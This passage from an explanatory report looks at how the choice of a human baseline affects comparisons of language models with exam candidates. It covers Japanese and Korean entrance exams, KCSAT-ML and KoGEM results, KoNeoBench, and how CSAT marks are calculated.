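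In Japan, the company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the national university-entrance exams of January 2026, with search engines blocked. It scored 97% overall and got full marks in nine of 15 subjects, including mathematics and chemistry, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). Its weakest subject was Japanese, at 90%. The average among the roughly 500,000 people who take these exams each year would have to be about 97% to match the model, and an exam on which most candidates scored that high would be of little use for selecting them.

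For these models and exams, the careful work described in earlier sections no longer changes the conclusion about whether the model beats the average candidate. A baseline that is off by 10 points would give the same result as a perfect one, though it would misstate how far ahead the model is.

### Where the baseline can still change the result

Smaller models, and large ones given little time to reason, often score in the same range as people. Several of the KCSAT-ML results fall between the lowest and highest possible averages for candidates.

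| Model and setting | Score on the 339 items | Compared with a candidate average of 30% to 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, little reasoning | 37.4% | could be above or below |
| Exaone 4.0 32B, with reasoning | 39.8% | could be above or below |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, with reasoning | 46.3% | could be above or below |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | 61.7% | could be above or below |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 74.0% | above |
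| HyperCLOVA X Seed Think 32B, with reasoning | 87.2% | above |
| Gemini 3 Pro, much reasoning | 99.4% | above |

The table lists Gemini 3 Pro at two reasoning settings. It beats the average candidate under any assumption when it reasons at length, but with little reasoning the result depends on where in the range the average lies. Gemini produced an average of 6,913 tokens per question with much reasoning and 23 with little. Long reasoning costs more, so a company that wants cheap or fast answers may well choose a setting where the result still depends on the human baseline.

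Models also differ widely on the same questions. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily reported a test of ten models on 50 questions, most of them from university-entrance exams. The five models from outside Korea, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 76 and 92 points. The best Korean model, Upstage's Solar Pro-2, scored 58. Solar Pro-2 would beat a group of candidates that averaged 50 on these questions but not a stronger group that averaged 65, while the five foreign models would beat both groups.

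The baseline also matters for particular skills, where a model's lead can be much smaller than its overall lead. On KoGEM, o1-preview beat people by 18 points overall and by about 31 on writing Korean in Roman letters, though only 18 questions tested that skill. On phonological alternation, the way sounds change when they meet in speech, it led by only 3 points, 70.1% to 66.9%, so a slightly stronger group of people would have beaten it.

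Kim and colleagues suspect that people do well on these questions because they can recall how a word sounds, while the models work from the spelling. To test this, they added a phonetic spelling of each answer option to the prompt, and the models' accuracy rose by 3.1% to 26.3% in relative terms. Even the largest of these gains would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 41.7% to 52.7%, still 14 points below people. The result for o1-preview, however, might change if the human baseline came from a different group of people.

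Recent models still lose to people on some language tasks. *KoNeoBench* (2026) tests whether models understand newly coined Korean words, and most average scores on its tasks were between 30 and 50 out of 100. Linguistics majors did better than GPT-5.4 on samples from the first two of its four tasks, but GPT-5.4 did better than the overall human group on a task that asks which specialised field a new word belongs to. Because these comparisons use different groups of people as well as different tasks, they don't show whether the majors would also have beaten GPT-5.4 on the specialised words, or whether people in general would have beaten it on the other tasks. KoNeoBench isn't an exam, so it has no official candidates to settle which group is the right one.

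Comparisons with the strongest candidates also remain sensitive to small errors in the baseline, because those candidates, like the models, lose few marks. On the subjects required by a highly competitive humanities programme at the University of Tokyo, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. bne IntelliNews also reports an estimate from Kawaijuku, a large chain of exam-preparation schools, that a score of 89% would give an applicant an even chance of admission in 2026. ChatGPT was 8 points above that mark in 2026. If the mark was about the same in 2025, ChatGPT was only about 2 points above it that year, and a small error in the estimate could have reversed the result.

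Near the top of the scale, how a score is calculated can matter as much as the choice of people for the baseline. In the test by Pyeon and colleagues, the small model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 "points". That matches 44 correct answers out of 46 (95.65%), and another reported score, 82.6, matches 38 out of 46. The scores are therefore probably percentages of questions answered correctly, not marks on the CSAT scale.

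Each candidate answers 30 of the 46 questions, 22 that everyone takes and eight from one of three electives, for a total of 100 marks. gpt-oss-20B's answers would earn 100 marks if both its mistakes were in an elective the candidate didn't choose, and 92 if both were on 4-mark questions that everyone takes. Both scores are far above an average candidate's, but a difference of 8 marks can separate a great many of the country's best candidates.
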